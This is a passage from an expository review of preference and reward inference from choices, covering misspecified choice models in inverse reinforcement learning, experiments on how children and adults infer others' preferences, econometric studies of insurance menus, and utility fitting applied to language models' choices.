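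In three of these, an agent crosses a grid with a 30% chance of slipping at each step. It can stop at a nearby square worth 1 or go on past lava to a goal whose value the learner has to infer. Hong and colleagues gradually made the agent more short-sighted, or more confident that it wouldn't slip. They ran similar tests in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, with agents that misjudged the engines or had not finished learning to fly. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the divergence between the two rules. They found no case in which a small mistake about the agent led to a disastrous inference.

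The two groups agree that a better model of the agent gives a better answer. They differ on how bad a poor model is, largely because they measured different things. Chan and colleagues compared the right bias with no bias at all, while Hong and colleagues tracked the error as the bias grew from zero. Chan and colleagues' score has no upper limit, so a learner that is confident and wrong receives a heavy penalty. In Lunar Lander, the learner inferred only the pad's position, a number between 0 and 1, so its error could not exceed 1.

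Having only one unknown also rules out the worst cases Skalse and Abate later proved possible, in which huge rewards in different places cancel out. Hong and colleagues' simulations are therefore good evidence that small mistakes are tolerable when the learner already knows nearly everything about the reward, but much weaker evidence about a learner who starts with no idea what an agent wants.

Assuming the wrong sensitivity is a milder mistake, and Bajgar and colleagues found that assuming one slightly too low can even help. They simulated four kinds of agent, from nearly random to nearly optimal, and ran their learner on each agent with each of the four sensitivities. With few demonstrations, the learner predicted the best actions most accurately when it assumed that the agent was noisier than it was. This assumption makes the learner treat each action as weaker evidence and stay closer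 to its prior, which is sensible after only a few observations. The assumed sensitivity mattered more with more demonstrations, but setting it slightly too low was still better than setting it slightly too high.

### Learning the bias from data

If assuming the wrong bias is risky, one alternative is to infer the bias along with the reward. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), before most of the work above. They replaced the fixed choice rule with a neural network that could learn from demonstrations how the agent plans.

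Learning how the agent planned could produce better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. But training requires a planner whose output changes smoothly with its settings, so the network had to approximate planning, and the approximation reduced accuracy far more than the flexibility increased it. Shah and colleagues concluded that, at least for the foreseeable future, learners would need some built-in knowledge of human biases as well as data.

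Better networks might reduce the approximation error, but they would not change Armstrong and Mindermann's result that a learner free to consider any way of planning can explain any behaviour with any reward. Chan and colleagues' results suggest a compromise in which the researcher specifies the kinds of bias and the learner infers their strength.

### The wrong menu

A learner can have the right choice rule and still be wrong about which options the agent had. Freedman and colleagues (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, found that some kinds of this error neither help nor harm on average, while others can be catastrophic.

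The logit rule makes it easy to construct an example of each. Suppose Alice values a cookie at 2 more than an apple, but the deli is out of cookies for five days, so she takes an apple each day. A learner who thinks cookies were available compares two explanations, that she prefers cookies by 2 or that she prefers apples by 2. With $\alpha = 1$, each apple she takes multiplies the odds in favour of the second explanation by $e^2$, or about 7.4. After five days, the odds in favour of this false explanation have grown by a factor of about 22,000.

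Now suppose the deli offers an apple, a slice of cake and a cookie, and the learner doesn't know about the cookie. Under the logit rule, the cookie doesn't change the odds of Alice choosing the apple over the cake. The learner can therefore still compare those two correctly using the days when Alice takes one of them, though it learns nothing about cookies.

### Choosing what to observe

So far the learner has taken whatever choices came along. If it can pick the menus, it can ask for the choice that should teach it most. One measure is the expected information gain of a menu $M$, which is the amount by which the learner expects its uncertainty $H$ to fall:

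$$\text{EIG}(M) = H(u \mid D) - \sum_{c \in M} P(c \mid M, D)\, H(u \mid D, c).$$

After seeing Alice take the eggplant and the cookie, the onlooker gave a probability of 0.68 to her caring about cookies, 0.23 to her caring about eggplant and 0.09 to her caring about nothing in the boxes. This is an uncertainty of 1.19 bits. Seeing her choose from the same three boxes again would reduce it by 0.06 bits on average, and the onlooker would learn only about whether she cares what is in the box. Seeing her choose between eggplant with an apple and turkey with a cookie would reduce it by 0.36 bits on average, about six times as much.

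Bajgar and colleagues applied this idea to sequences of actions. For each question, up to 30 in all, their learner chose a square on the grid and a simulated expert demonstrated five steps from there. With QVIRL's approximate posterior, the learner chose its questions almost as well as with samples from ValueWalk. With AVRIL, it stopped improving after about 10 questions. We would expect this from AVRIL's overconfidence, because a learner that underestimates its uncertainty can't tell which questions would reduce it.

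They also tested the method in Lunar Lander, where the learner began with one demonstration and could then ask for 10 steps from any of 100 starting positions. Over 10 runs, the learner did much better when it chose positions by expected information gain than at random. A second rule, which selects the positions where the learner's current plan risks the largest losses, also did much better than random choice.

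Choosing starting positions well reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but it doesn't change the environment. Cao and colleagues proved that if rewards can depend on the action as well as the state, even a demonstration from every starting position leaves one number per state undetermined. To find those numbers, the learner would have to choose environments instead. The calculation also relies on the choice rule the learner assumes. If that rule is wrong, the menu that looks most informative may be the one on which the agent's behaviour is most misleading.

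### Agents built from the researchers' own models

Helzner's simulated agents are programmed to follow the logit rule with a single sensitivity. Bajgar and colleagues' grid experts are too, and the learner is given the exact sensitivity except in the test of wrong values. Success in these simulations shows that a method works when its assumptions are true, but it is not evidence that those assumptions are true of shoppers or language models.

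Failures in these simulations are more informative than successes. If a learner can barely recover the beliefs of an agent built to match its model, there is little reason to expect it to do better with a real agent and the same number of choices.

Adding biases makes the agents more realistic, but the researchers still choose the biases. Chan and colleagues gave each agent one bias, in a form that fits easily into the planning equation. They acknowledge that real people have a mixture of biases, some of them still undiscovered. A learner could handle every bias they included and still fail on others.

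Hong and colleagues came closest to avoiding this problem. They recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity, a bias the researchers did not have to invent, and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways to reach the pad. As the researchers moved the learner's model of the players step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation, the learner's estimate of the pad's position steadily improved. But the researchers knew the players' goal only because they had set the task, and they had to assume that landing on the pad was all the players wanted.

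## Experiments on how people infer preferences

Psychologists have tested whether people infer preferences as the Bayesian choice model prescribes. They show participants a menu and a choice from it, ask what the chooser likes, and compare the answers with the model's. In most of these experiments the chooser is a puppet or an invented person with no real preferences, so a close match shows that people's inferences resemble the model's, but not that either would be correct about a real person.

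### What children conclude

Kushnir, Xu and Wellman ran the squirrel puppet experiment with children aged 3 and 4. After the puppet took five red discs from the box, the experimenter laid out a red disc, a blue flower and a yellow cylinder, and asked the child to pick the one Squirrel liked. Each child did this twice, with different toys the second time, so a child who guessed would pick the puppet's toy 0.67 times on average. The children picked it an average of 0.96 times when the box held only that toy, 1.29 times when half the toys were that kind, and 1.67 times when 18% were.

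Lucas and colleagues found that the choice model fitted this pattern well, with one possible exception. If the box holds only red discs, the puppet's choices reveal nothing about its preferences, so the children should have guessed. They picked the red disc slightly more often than chance, though the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps the children thought that the puppet could have taken nothing. When Lucas and colleagues added this option to the model, it matched the children's choices more closely. If this explanation is right, the effect should disappear when children know that the puppet has to take something.

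Children also infer how strong a preference is. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues, 31 preschoolers watched a puppet choose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. The puppet never chose between A and B. Although it had taken B more often in total, 86% of the children said it would prefer A. 82% thought the puppet would prefer A to a new toy, 57% thought it would prefer B to a new toy, and 36% thought it would prefer C to a new toy.

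The logit rule gives the same order. With $\alpha = 1$ and a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable utilities are 0.81 for A, 0.01 for B and −0.83 for C. The new toy's utility stays at 0, so the puppet would choose A over the new toy 69% of the time, B over it 50% of the time and C over it 30% of the time.

Children also have to work out how far other people share their tastes. Repacholi and Gopnik showed toddlers an adult who enjoyed raw broccoli and was disgusted by crackers, the reverse of most toddlers' own tastes. The adult then held out a hand and asked for some food. The 18-month-olds offered broccoli 69% of the time. The 14-month-olds offered it only 12.5% of the time, and nearly all their other offers were crackers.

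Lucas and colleagues explain this change with the two versions of the choice model described earlier, one in which everyone has the same utilities and one in which each person has their own. They simulated a child who watches a parent and a sibling with broadly similar tastes, and who sees ten times as many of its own choices as of theirs. After a few observations, the shared version was more probable, so the simulated child expected the adult to want crackers. After more observations, the individual version became more probable, and broccoli became the better offer.

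The simulation does not fully match the children's behavior. If the two versions start out equally probable, the simulated chance of offering crackers rises briefly before it falls, but Repacholi and Gopnik's results show no such rise. Giving the shared version a prior probability of 0.9 brings the simulation closer to the children's behavior, but the experiment did not test whether children start with that prior.

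A learner must also decide which features to consider. Lucas and colleagues modelled an experiment in which two-year-olds used two adults' reactions to choose between hidden objects. Increasing the number of features in the model from 12 to 30 barely lowered its correlation with the children's choices. Adding features may therefore do little harm to predictions of choices, but it makes the utilities of single features harder to identify.

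Leaving a feature out is more dangerous. Lucas and colleagues warn that if someone chooses by a feature that a child doesn't notice, the child may wrongly conclude that the person likes other features that tend to come with it. For example, Alice may choose the tuna box because it is the only one without nuts. An onlooker who never thinks of nuts will conclude that she loves tuna, and watching her choose more lunches from the same menu will make the onlooker more certain.

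### Ranking 47 choices

Jern and colleagues ran a much more detailed test with 85 students. Each student received 47 cards, each showing what one person had chosen and turned down. The options were bags of candy for 43 students, who ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked candy X. For the other 42, the options were sets of electric shocks, and they ranked the cards by how well the person seemed to tolerate shock X.

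Jern and colleagues compared the average rankings with four ways of ordering the choices. A rank correlation of 1 means that two orders are identical:

| What determines the order | Candies | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of X after the choice | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Probability that X is the best item | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the choice if X is the best item | −0.51 | −0.28 |
| How improbable the choice was overall | 0.74 | 0.59 |

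The models in the last two rows each leave out part of Bayes's rule, and they fit much worse. The students seem to have considered both how likely the choice was if the person liked X and how likely it was overall. Jern and colleagues did not fit the full model to the rankings, and changing the mean and standard deviation of its prior made little difference.

The students also recognised when a choice could not reveal anything about X. On average, both groups ranked the 13 choices with either a single option or X in every option at the bottom. They ranked the single-option choices lowest, although both kinds are equally uninformative.

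The students made a clearer mistake with shocks. Almost anyone would accept one shock to avoid four others, so this choice reveals almost nothing about which shock is mild, and the model's expected utility for X stays at −4.00. The students ranked the choice 23.5 on average, near the middle of the 47.

### Rules of thumb as a rival explanation

People might get similar answers without thinking about utilities. Jern and colleagues built an alternative model that scores each choice by up to ten cues, such as how many candies the person took and how many bags they turned down. They call this model feature-based, but its features describe the choice rather than the candies. Although they fitted the cue weights to the students' rankings, the feature-based model did worse than the choice model on candies even with all ten cues. On shocks, it needed only two cues to do better than the choice model.

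A model with many adjustable weights may fit old data well and predict new data badly. Jern and colleagues therefore held back some of the choices and used the cue model to predict their ranks. Its average correlation was 0.77 for candies and 0.69 for shocks. A version that penalised large weights reached 0.85 and 0.88, so on shocks it nearly matched the choice model's 0.90.

Students also differed in which model matched them best. Of the 39 whose shock rankings the researchers analysed, 21 were closer to a single-cue model than to the choice model, though the best cue varied from student to student. *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, an earlier report on the ranking task by Jern, Lucas and Kemp, points out that both accounts could be right, since the choice model may describe what people work out and the cues may be how they do it.

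Newtson proposed in 1974 that a choice is stronger evidence of liking X if fewer other things come with X, and if the person gives up more things to get it. These two cues can conflict. Suppose Lee takes a bag with candies X and A over two other bags of two candies each, while Rachel takes X alone over two single candies. Lee's choice is stronger evidence by the second cue, because Lee gave up four candies and Rachel gave up two. Rachel's choice is stronger evidence by the first cue, because nothing else came with X.

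The choice model resolves the conflict by predicting that Rachel's choice is slightly stronger evidence of a preference for X than Lee's. With the same two utility levels and prior as in the earlier candy example, the expected utility of X is 1.556 for Rachel and 1.545 for Lee. Jern and colleagues showed 160 people eight pairs of choices, including this pair and five others that Newtson had used. In all eight pairs, people on average agreed with the model about which choice was stronger evidence. But the experiment could not show whether they found the evidence much stronger in some pairs than in others, so it tested only the direction of the model's predictions.

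Rules of thumb did even better in an experiment on goods that interact. Bergen and colleagues gave 480 people scenarios like the one about John's holiday, where they saw one choice and said which of two new options the chooser should take. There were 11 scenarios, each with 16 sets of quantities. The researchers also tested two simple rules. One picks the option with more of whichever good the chooser seemed to favour, and the other picks the option whose proportions are closest to the first choice. Averaging their correlations over the scenarios of each kind gives:

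| Kind of goods in the scenario | Substitutes formula | Complements formula | Cobb-Douglas formula | "More of the favourite" | "Same proportions" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Complements | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

People clearly treated complements, such as wheels and frames, differently from other goods, but Bergen and colleagues found no evidence that people distinguished substitutes from Cobb-Douglas goods. In each row, one of the simple rules does about as well as the best formula. Unlike the rules, the formulas captured that people thought some options were only slightly better and others much better.

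### Which choice rule observers assume

An observer needs a choice rule to infer utilities from choices, but these judgments only partly show which rule people use. Jern and colleagues repeated their analysis of the 47 choices with probit and with the linear rule, which makes choice probabilities proportional to utility. On candies, both did almost as well as logit, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.96 against 0.98. On shocks, probit matched logit's 0.90, but the linear rule's correlation was only 0.71. A rule under which people always take the best option also gives much the same predictions for the 47 choices and for the Newtson pairs.

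Rankings can't separate these choice rules because they show only which choices are stronger evidence of a preference, not how much stronger. Most rules that favour better options will rank the choices similarly. For example, two observers, one using logit and the other probit, could rank every card identically and still disagree about how large a very strong preference is.

Jern and colleagues designed a third experiment to test whether observers expect people to choose perfectly. They showed 30 participants eight pairs of choices that would be equally informative if everyone always took the best option. In some pairs, one person had made a choice once and the other had made the same choice several times. Participants thought the repeated choices were stronger evidence of a preference, even though repetition adds no information if people choose perfectly. Their judgments agreed with the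 logit model in all eight pairs.

So observers expect some noise, at least in choices between candies. Jern and colleagues doubt that people would expect any in a choice between $10 and $20. The experiment rules out a model in which observers assume that people choose perfectly, but it doesn't rule out a probit rule or a logit rule with a different sensitivity. Judgments can sometimes rule out a noisy rule too. Lucas and colleagues found that a simple version of elimination by aspects, in which the chooser discards options feature by feature, failed to reproduce many of the children's basic responses.

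### Ignorance, temptation and awkwardness

So far the observers have assumed that choosers know their options and pursue what they like. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tested what people infer when this may be false. Participants saw a map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store, and the route someone took to lunch. On one route, the person heads for the cafe but goes into a donut store on the way. On the other, the person reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the donuts.

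In the first experiment, 120 participants had already seen the person go to the cafe twice and knew that the person was well informed. They rated four explanations for one of the routes. Participants rated giving in to temptation highest for the first route and avoiding temptation highest for the second. These explanations correspond to naïve hyperbolic discounting, in which a person doesn't foresee a change of mind, and sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, in which the person does.

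The second experiment left out the earlier trips and allowed for the person's ignorance. 31 people explained the first route in their own words, and 40 explained the second. Many thought the person was unaware of the nearer donut store or mistaken about the noodle shop being open. Participants gave such mistakes and simple preferences as explanations more often than temptation, and the Bayesian model also gave them higher probability. Temptation explains the first route only if the person values the cafe more than the donuts, but not by enough to resist the donuts. Few combinations of utilities meet both conditions, so this explanation has a lower probability on average.

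In the third experiment, 50 people saw someone go to the donut store twice and take the long route to the cafe once. A learner without a model of temptation infers a preference for donuts. Evans and colleagues' model gave the cafe a 59% chance of being the real favourite, and 54% of participants chose the cafe. The margin of error on the 54% is at least 7 points, so the participants may have been evenly split. The 54% also measures how many people chose the cafe, not how confident each person was. The result does show that about half the participants did not simply choose the place visited more often.

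Observers also take social awkwardness into account. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) reports experiments using stories about sharing food. In these experiments, 481 people judged how much a character wanted the food, and 237 judged desire and physical effort together. When two characters bit into the same burrito, observers were more likely to infer that the cutlery was far away if the relationship was formal. Sharing a burrito this way is more awkward for colleagues than for close friends, so colleagues would need a stronger reason to do it. A learner that ignored this awkwardness would miss evidence that the cutlery was hard to get.

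### Predicting real people

In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis came closer to testing whether observers are right. In their game, one player chooses between two ways of paying both players. In the first experiment, 83 students watched four computer players and predicted their next choices. One was programmed to favor higher payoffs for both players, one to favor only its own payoff, one to give the other player less, and one to reduce its own payoff.

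Stanley and colleagues' Utility Bayesian Model starts with a prior over the weights a player puts on each payoff and updates it after every choice. They scored it by how well it predicted the students' predictions, with lower scores better:

| Model of the student | Score |
|---|---|
| Bayesian, any combination of weights | 5,811 |
| Bayesian, best set of a few fixed types of player | about 8,470 |
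| Never updates its prior | 10,684 |
| Considers only the latest choice | 12,058 |
| Guesses at random | 13,272 |
| Bayesian, starts with the true mix of the four players | 17,381 |

The students evidently combined their earlier beliefs with the players' new choices rather than sorting players into a few types. The model in the last row has the best-informed prior of any model, but it describes the students worst. The comparison is uneven because Stanley and colleagues fixed that prior in advance but fitted the first two models to each student. Still, a model that describes human observers well can be quite different from one that is accurate about the players.

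In the second experiment, 73 students played with one another and took turns to choose and to predict. This allowed Stanley and colleagues to compare what choosers valued with what predictors initially expected. Their formula includes envy, a dislike of being behind, and guilt, a dislike of being ahead:

| Average weight | Choosers | Predictors' expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0.68 | 0.46 |
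| Other player's payoff | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Envy | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Guilt | 0.26 | −0.04 |

Predictors were right that people care most about their own payoff, but they seem to have been wrong about inequality. They expected more envy than guilt, and the choosers showed the opposite. Predictors also expected choices to be about half as sensitive to utility as they actually were, although this estimate mixes their beliefs about the choosers with noise in their own predictions.

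The apparent mistake about envy and guilt may partly be a problem of identification. Suppose the utility of a split is a weighted sum of the two payoffs, minus envy times the amount by which the player is behind and guilt times the amount by which the player is ahead. Consider two players:

| | Own payoff | Other's payoff | Envy | Guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous but envious | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
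| Selfish but guilty | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Both players value a split of 5 for themselves and 1 for the other person at 2.7, and a split of 1 and 5 at 0.7. They agree about every other split too, so we could not tell them apart from any choices between splits. They agree because the amount by which a player is ahead, minus the amount by which they are behind, is the difference between the payoffs.

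Stanley and colleagues argue that separate weights for envy and guilt make both identifiable. That would be true if their formula had no weight for the other player's payoff, but it has one. Their full formula also raises each term to a power, which in principle makes the weights identifiable. But the predictors' fitted powers averaged between 0.85 and 1.08, and at exactly 1 the weights are again not identifiable. The predictors' average weights differ from the choosers' in the same direction as the first player's differ from the second's. Some of the disagreement between predictors and choosers may therefore be similar behaviour described with different weights.

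### What agreement between observers is worth

We can't tell from choices alone how an agent turns wants into actions, and Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions about this. These experiments show some assumptions that a learner could use. Participants took choosing something as a sign of liking it, which amounts to assuming that $\alpha$ is positive. They also expected some noise in the agent's choices and allowed for ignorance and temptation.

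But people can agree about what someone prefers and still be wrong. Seven of the eight 14-month-olds who saw the adult enjoy broccoli offered crackers. Adults may also project their own preferences onto others, though more subtly. Jern and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Orhun and Urminsky, in which people's own attitudes to political candidates influenced their judgments of other people's attitudes, even when those people had voted differently. Stanley and colleagues found no sign that students projected their own weights onto others. However, their method recovered some weights poorly in simulations, and noisy estimates make a real correlation look smaller.

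Experience should correct many shared mistakes. Someone who misjudges a friend's taste in food will probably find out at the next dinner, and the toddlers had stopped making their mistake by 18 months. This gives us some reason to trust assumptions that people rely on every day. But seeing only more choices of the same kind can't correct a mistaken belief that predicts those choices as well as the true one does. If observers all mistook the generous but envious player for a selfish but guilty one, they would continue to agree with each other and predict the player's choices correctly.

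Human judgment is a better guide to broad assumptions, such as that people tend to choose what they like, than to the exact choice rule or the strength of a bias. Evans and colleagues used human judgments as the standard for their model, arguing that people are good at inferring preferences in simple, familiar situations, but they made finding another standard a priority for further work. One of their examples is a person who smokes every day and wishes to quit. Observers might all attribute the smoking to temptation, but they would need evidence beyond the smoking itself to check this, such as whether the smoker pays for help to stop.

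## Utilities fitted to consumers and language models

Nobody knows the true utilities of a household that buys insurance or a language model that picks between two gambles, so researchers have to check the fitted utilities indirectly. They can test whether these utilities predict choices left out of the fitting or other kinds of behaviour, or compare them with the results of another method.

The easiest check is to predict more choices of the same kind, but a model with the wrong utilities can still predict them well, as McFadden's did in the BART forecast.

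### When the menu is unknown

Economists usually know what a consumer bought, but often not which alternatives the consumer considered. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues studied this problem in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2021), using data on 111,890 households that bought collision cover from a large American car insurer between 1998 and 2007. Each household chose whether to pay the first $100, $200, $250, $500 or $1,000 of a repair bill itself, an amount called the deductible. Lower deductibles cost more per year. The average household had an 8.8% chance of making a claim in a year.

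Suppose a household facing average risk and prices picks the $250 deductible. It pays $65 a year more than it would for the $500 deductible and saves $250 if it makes a claim, an average saving of $22 a year. If the household considered all five deductibles, it must dislike risk intensely. Under the form of utility that Barseghyan and colleagues use, it would pay at least about $400 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000, four times the average loss. But if the sales agent never mentioned the $500 deductible, a much less cautious household could have made the same choice.

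More households chose the $200 deductible (15.2%) than chose $100 and $250 combined, which suggests that many menus were limited. The insurer charged the same extra amount, $d$, for going from $250 to $200 as for going from $200 to $100. A household that is indifferent to risk and has claim probability $\mu$ should prefer $200 to $250 only if $50\mu > d$, and $200 to $100 only if $100\mu < d$. These conditions can't both hold, so either $100 or $250 is always better than $200. The same is true for almost every household at any plausible level of risk aversion.

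Barseghyan and colleagues assume only that each household considered at least three of the five deductibles. They look for every distribution of risk aversion that could have produced the observed choices with some pattern of menus, so their result is a range. The table gives this range as the amount above the average loss of $100 that a household with average risk aversion would pay to avoid the 10% chance of losing $1,000. The last row is from an earlier study of Israeli car insurance by Cohen and Einav, who assumed that people considered every deductible.

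| Assumption about menus | Risk premium |
|---|---|
| Any menus with at least three deductibles | $62 to $307 |
| Menus drawn at random, whatever the household's tastes | $115 to $117 |
| Each deductible has its own chance of being on the menu, whatever the household's tastes | $211 to $216 |
| Everyone considers every deductible (Israeli data) | $267 |

The ranges in the second and third rows are narrow because each depends on a detailed assumption about how menus form. The ranges don't overlap, so at least one assumption must be wrong, but a researcher who had tried only one could not have detected the problem from the width of its range. Under the weaker assumption in the first row, the data are consistent with at least a quarter of households being practically indifferent to risk.

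If the number of deductibles a household considers doesn't depend on its risk aversion, at least 76% of households must have considered fewer than five. This figure depends on the choice rule, because in the basic model the only explanation for a surprising choice is that the household didn't consider every deductible. Barseghyan and colleagues also allowed for random noise in how households value deductibles. A little noise left the lower end of the range for risk aversion almost unchanged, but when the noise was half as large as the typical price difference between neighbouring deductibles, they could no longer rule out that every household was indifferent to risk. Insurers could help by recording which deductibles their agents quote, though this wouldn't show which ones a household ignored.

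Consumers may also see every option without knowing what each is worth to them. Gualdani and Sinha (2019), in *Identification and Inference in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information*, make almost no assumptions about how much a consumer knows. They too generally get a range of possible utilities, though the range was narrow in several of their simulations.

### Several tastes, or one taste with mistakes

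Suppose Alice takes the eggplant on 88 days out of 100 and the tuna on the other 12. She may always prefer eggplant and sometimes grab the wrong box, or she may want tuna on days when she goes to the gym. A helper should always bring her eggplant in the first case, but should bring her tuna on gym days in the second.

We could explain any set of choices perfectly by giving each one its own preference, or explain them all with one preference and call the exceptions errors. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, proposes a compromise. Let $\varepsilon_k$ be the smallest number of choices that $k$ rankings of the options leave unexplained. The learner picks the $k$ that minimises

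$$k + \lambda\, \varepsilon_k.$$

An extra ranking is worthwhile only if it explains at least $1/\lambda$ more choices. Suppose one ranking leaves 12 choices unexplained, two leave 3, and three leave 2. Counting 1 for each ranking and $\lambda$ for each unexplained choice, the totals with $\lambda = 0.2$ are 3.4, 2.6 and 3.4, so the learner infers two rankings. With $\lambda = 0.05$ they are 1.6, 2.15 and 3.1, so it infers one ranking and treats the 12 unexplained choices as mistakes. A Bayesian learner makes the same trade-off through its prior on the number of rankings.

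Liang proves that with enough data and a suitable $\lambda$, this method very probably finds the right number of rankings, provided the agent has only a few rankings, follows them with few errors, and makes clearly different choices under each. A real preference then produces the same kind of exception repeatedly, while errors show no clear pattern. Liang applies the method to Crawford and Pendakur's study of milk purchases by 500 Danish households. No single utility function could explain the purchases of more than two-thirds of the households, and it took five to explain them all. The fifth accounted for only eight households, and Liang's method treats it as noise.

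Identifying the rankings is harder than counting them. Suppose Alice uses three rankings of sandwiches: eggplant, turkey, tuna on cold days; eggplant, tuna, turkey on warm days; and tuna, turkey, eggplant when she is in a hurry. Two rankings would allow exactly the same choices from every menu: eggplant, turkey, tuna; and the reverse. Liang proves that for most sets of rankings, some other set allows exactly the same choices. The learner's difficulty comes from not knowing which ranking applied on which day, so an onlooker who also noted the weather and Alice's schedule could separate her rankings.

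### Why economists report prices

Choices alone don't determine the scale of utility, so a fitted value of 1.5 for a cookie means little by itself. Economists get round this by dividing it by the fitted value of money. If a feature has utility $u_k$ and each dollar spent costs the agent $m$ in utility, choices determine $\alpha u_k$ and $\alpha m$, and the unknown sensitivity cancels:

$$\text{willingness to pay} = \frac{\alpha u_k}{\alpha m} = \frac{u_k}{m}.$$

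If the fit gives a utility of 1.5 for a cookie and −0.5 for each dollar spent, Alice would pay up to $3 for a cookie. If she had chosen half as attentively, both fitted utilities would have been half as large, but the maximum she would pay would still be $3.

The ratio doesn't show who would enjoy a cookie more. Bob may be willing to pay only $1 because he has less money than Alice. The ratio also becomes unstable when price hardly affects the agent's choices, because the researcher is then dividing by a number close to zero.

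### Fitting a ranking to a language model's choices

In February 2025, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues fitted utilities to language models in *Utility Engineering*. They had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or the model receiving a horse. Each outcome has its own utility, without any breakdown into features. Their choice model is named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of outcome $i$ as normally distributed around a mean $\mu_i$ with variance $\sigma_i^2$, so that

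$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two means are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model picks the better outcome 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that each model's forced choices fitted a coherent ranking, and that the rankings included preferences the models' developers hadn't intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others. This would be alarming if the rankings guided what models do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) object that forced choices are unlike the situations in which misaligned behaviour would matter.

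Zhou and Ackerman first repeated the fitting with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. They fitted each model in four domains (religions, animal species, countries and political policies), which made 28 fits. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in every fit. Some of these predictions were probably easy, because outcomes in three of the domains combine a group with a number of lives saved, and a model that simply favoured larger numbers would be predictable on many pairs. Accuracy was lowest for policies, the only domain without such numbers.

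Some models are less predictable. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, applied the full Bayesian method to six small models' choices between lotteries. They tried many forms of utility function for each model and kept the best. The best function predicted 93.9% of held-out choices for a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions, but only 69.6% for the version without that training. For a reasoning model built on Llama, it predicted 60.1%, where chance is 50%. Wang and colleagues warn that many earlier researchers interpreted fitted utilities without closely checking how well those utilities predicted a model's choices. All six models also scored "average" on a standard questionnaire about financial risk, although their choices between lotteries led to quite different utility functions.

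A consistent ranking may not be a preference. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes forced choices between every pair of items in four datasets. One dataset covers jokes and another covers whom to sacrifice in a moral dilemma, but the other two cover facts (populations and half-lives). A model can rank countries by population very consistently without preferring any of them. Several rankings predicted the models' choices better than one did. Liang's results suggest caution here too, because rankings that predict a model's choices better aren't necessarily the ones it uses.

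### Reading preferences from token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score and picks one by the logit rule, with the scores in place of utilities and $\alpha$ equal to one over the temperature. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) therefore read the scores for the answers "A" and "B" directly for seven models whose parameters are public. For five closed models, they estimated the probabilities of the two answers, mostly from repeated choices.

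The formula alone doesn't make the scores utilities. A model completing the sentence "The capital of France is" follows the same rule, and its high score for "Paris" isn't a taste for Paris. Buchanan and Foster therefore tested whether the scores behave like utilities when a model chooses between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its risk. A score of 1 is perfect:

| Requirement | Range across 12 models |
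|---|---|
| Prefer a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 for every model |
| If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Treat two identical portfolios alike | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Keep the odds between two portfolios the same when a clearly worse third one joins the menu | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The models ranked portfolios sensibly, but the strength of their preferences depended on the presentation. When both portfolios were identical, nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1, which means they nearly always gave the same label. On the last test, a score of 0.920 means that adding the third portfolio changes the odds by a factor of 1.17, and a score of 0.122 means a factor of about 15. A learner who fitted utilities to pairs could therefore predict the order of a model's preferences on a larger menu and still be far wrong about the probabilities.

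Buchanan and Foster removed the effect of position from most of their estimates by showing each pair in both orders and averaging. Another precaution is to check how well position alone explains the choices. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) does this for a language model choosing between ways of running a simulated emergency department, comparing the fitted choice model with a benchmark that uses only the order of the options.

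All 12 models disliked risk. Buchanan and Foster describe a portfolio's utility as

$$V = r - \beta\,(r^2 + s^2),$$

where $r$ is the expected return and $s$ the standard deviation, both in per cent, and a larger $\beta$ means more dislike of risk. Take a portfolio with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and a safer one with 6% and 10%. The two have equal utility when $\beta$ is about 0.0046. The estimates ranged from 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B, which implies a preference for the riskier portfolio, to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B, which implies a preference for the safer one. An investor who delegated this choice without further instructions would get a different portfolio depending on the model.

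They also trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen values of $\beta$, and its choices matched the targets closely. Such training could restore some of the advantage of simulations, because the researcher would know in advance what the model's utilities are in one task.

### Willingness to pay for a hotel room

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models choose between two hotel rooms on behalf of a user, in 240 pairs. They fitted a logit model and converted the results into Hong Kong dollars. For comparison, they used a 2015 study of human guests by Masiero and colleagues:

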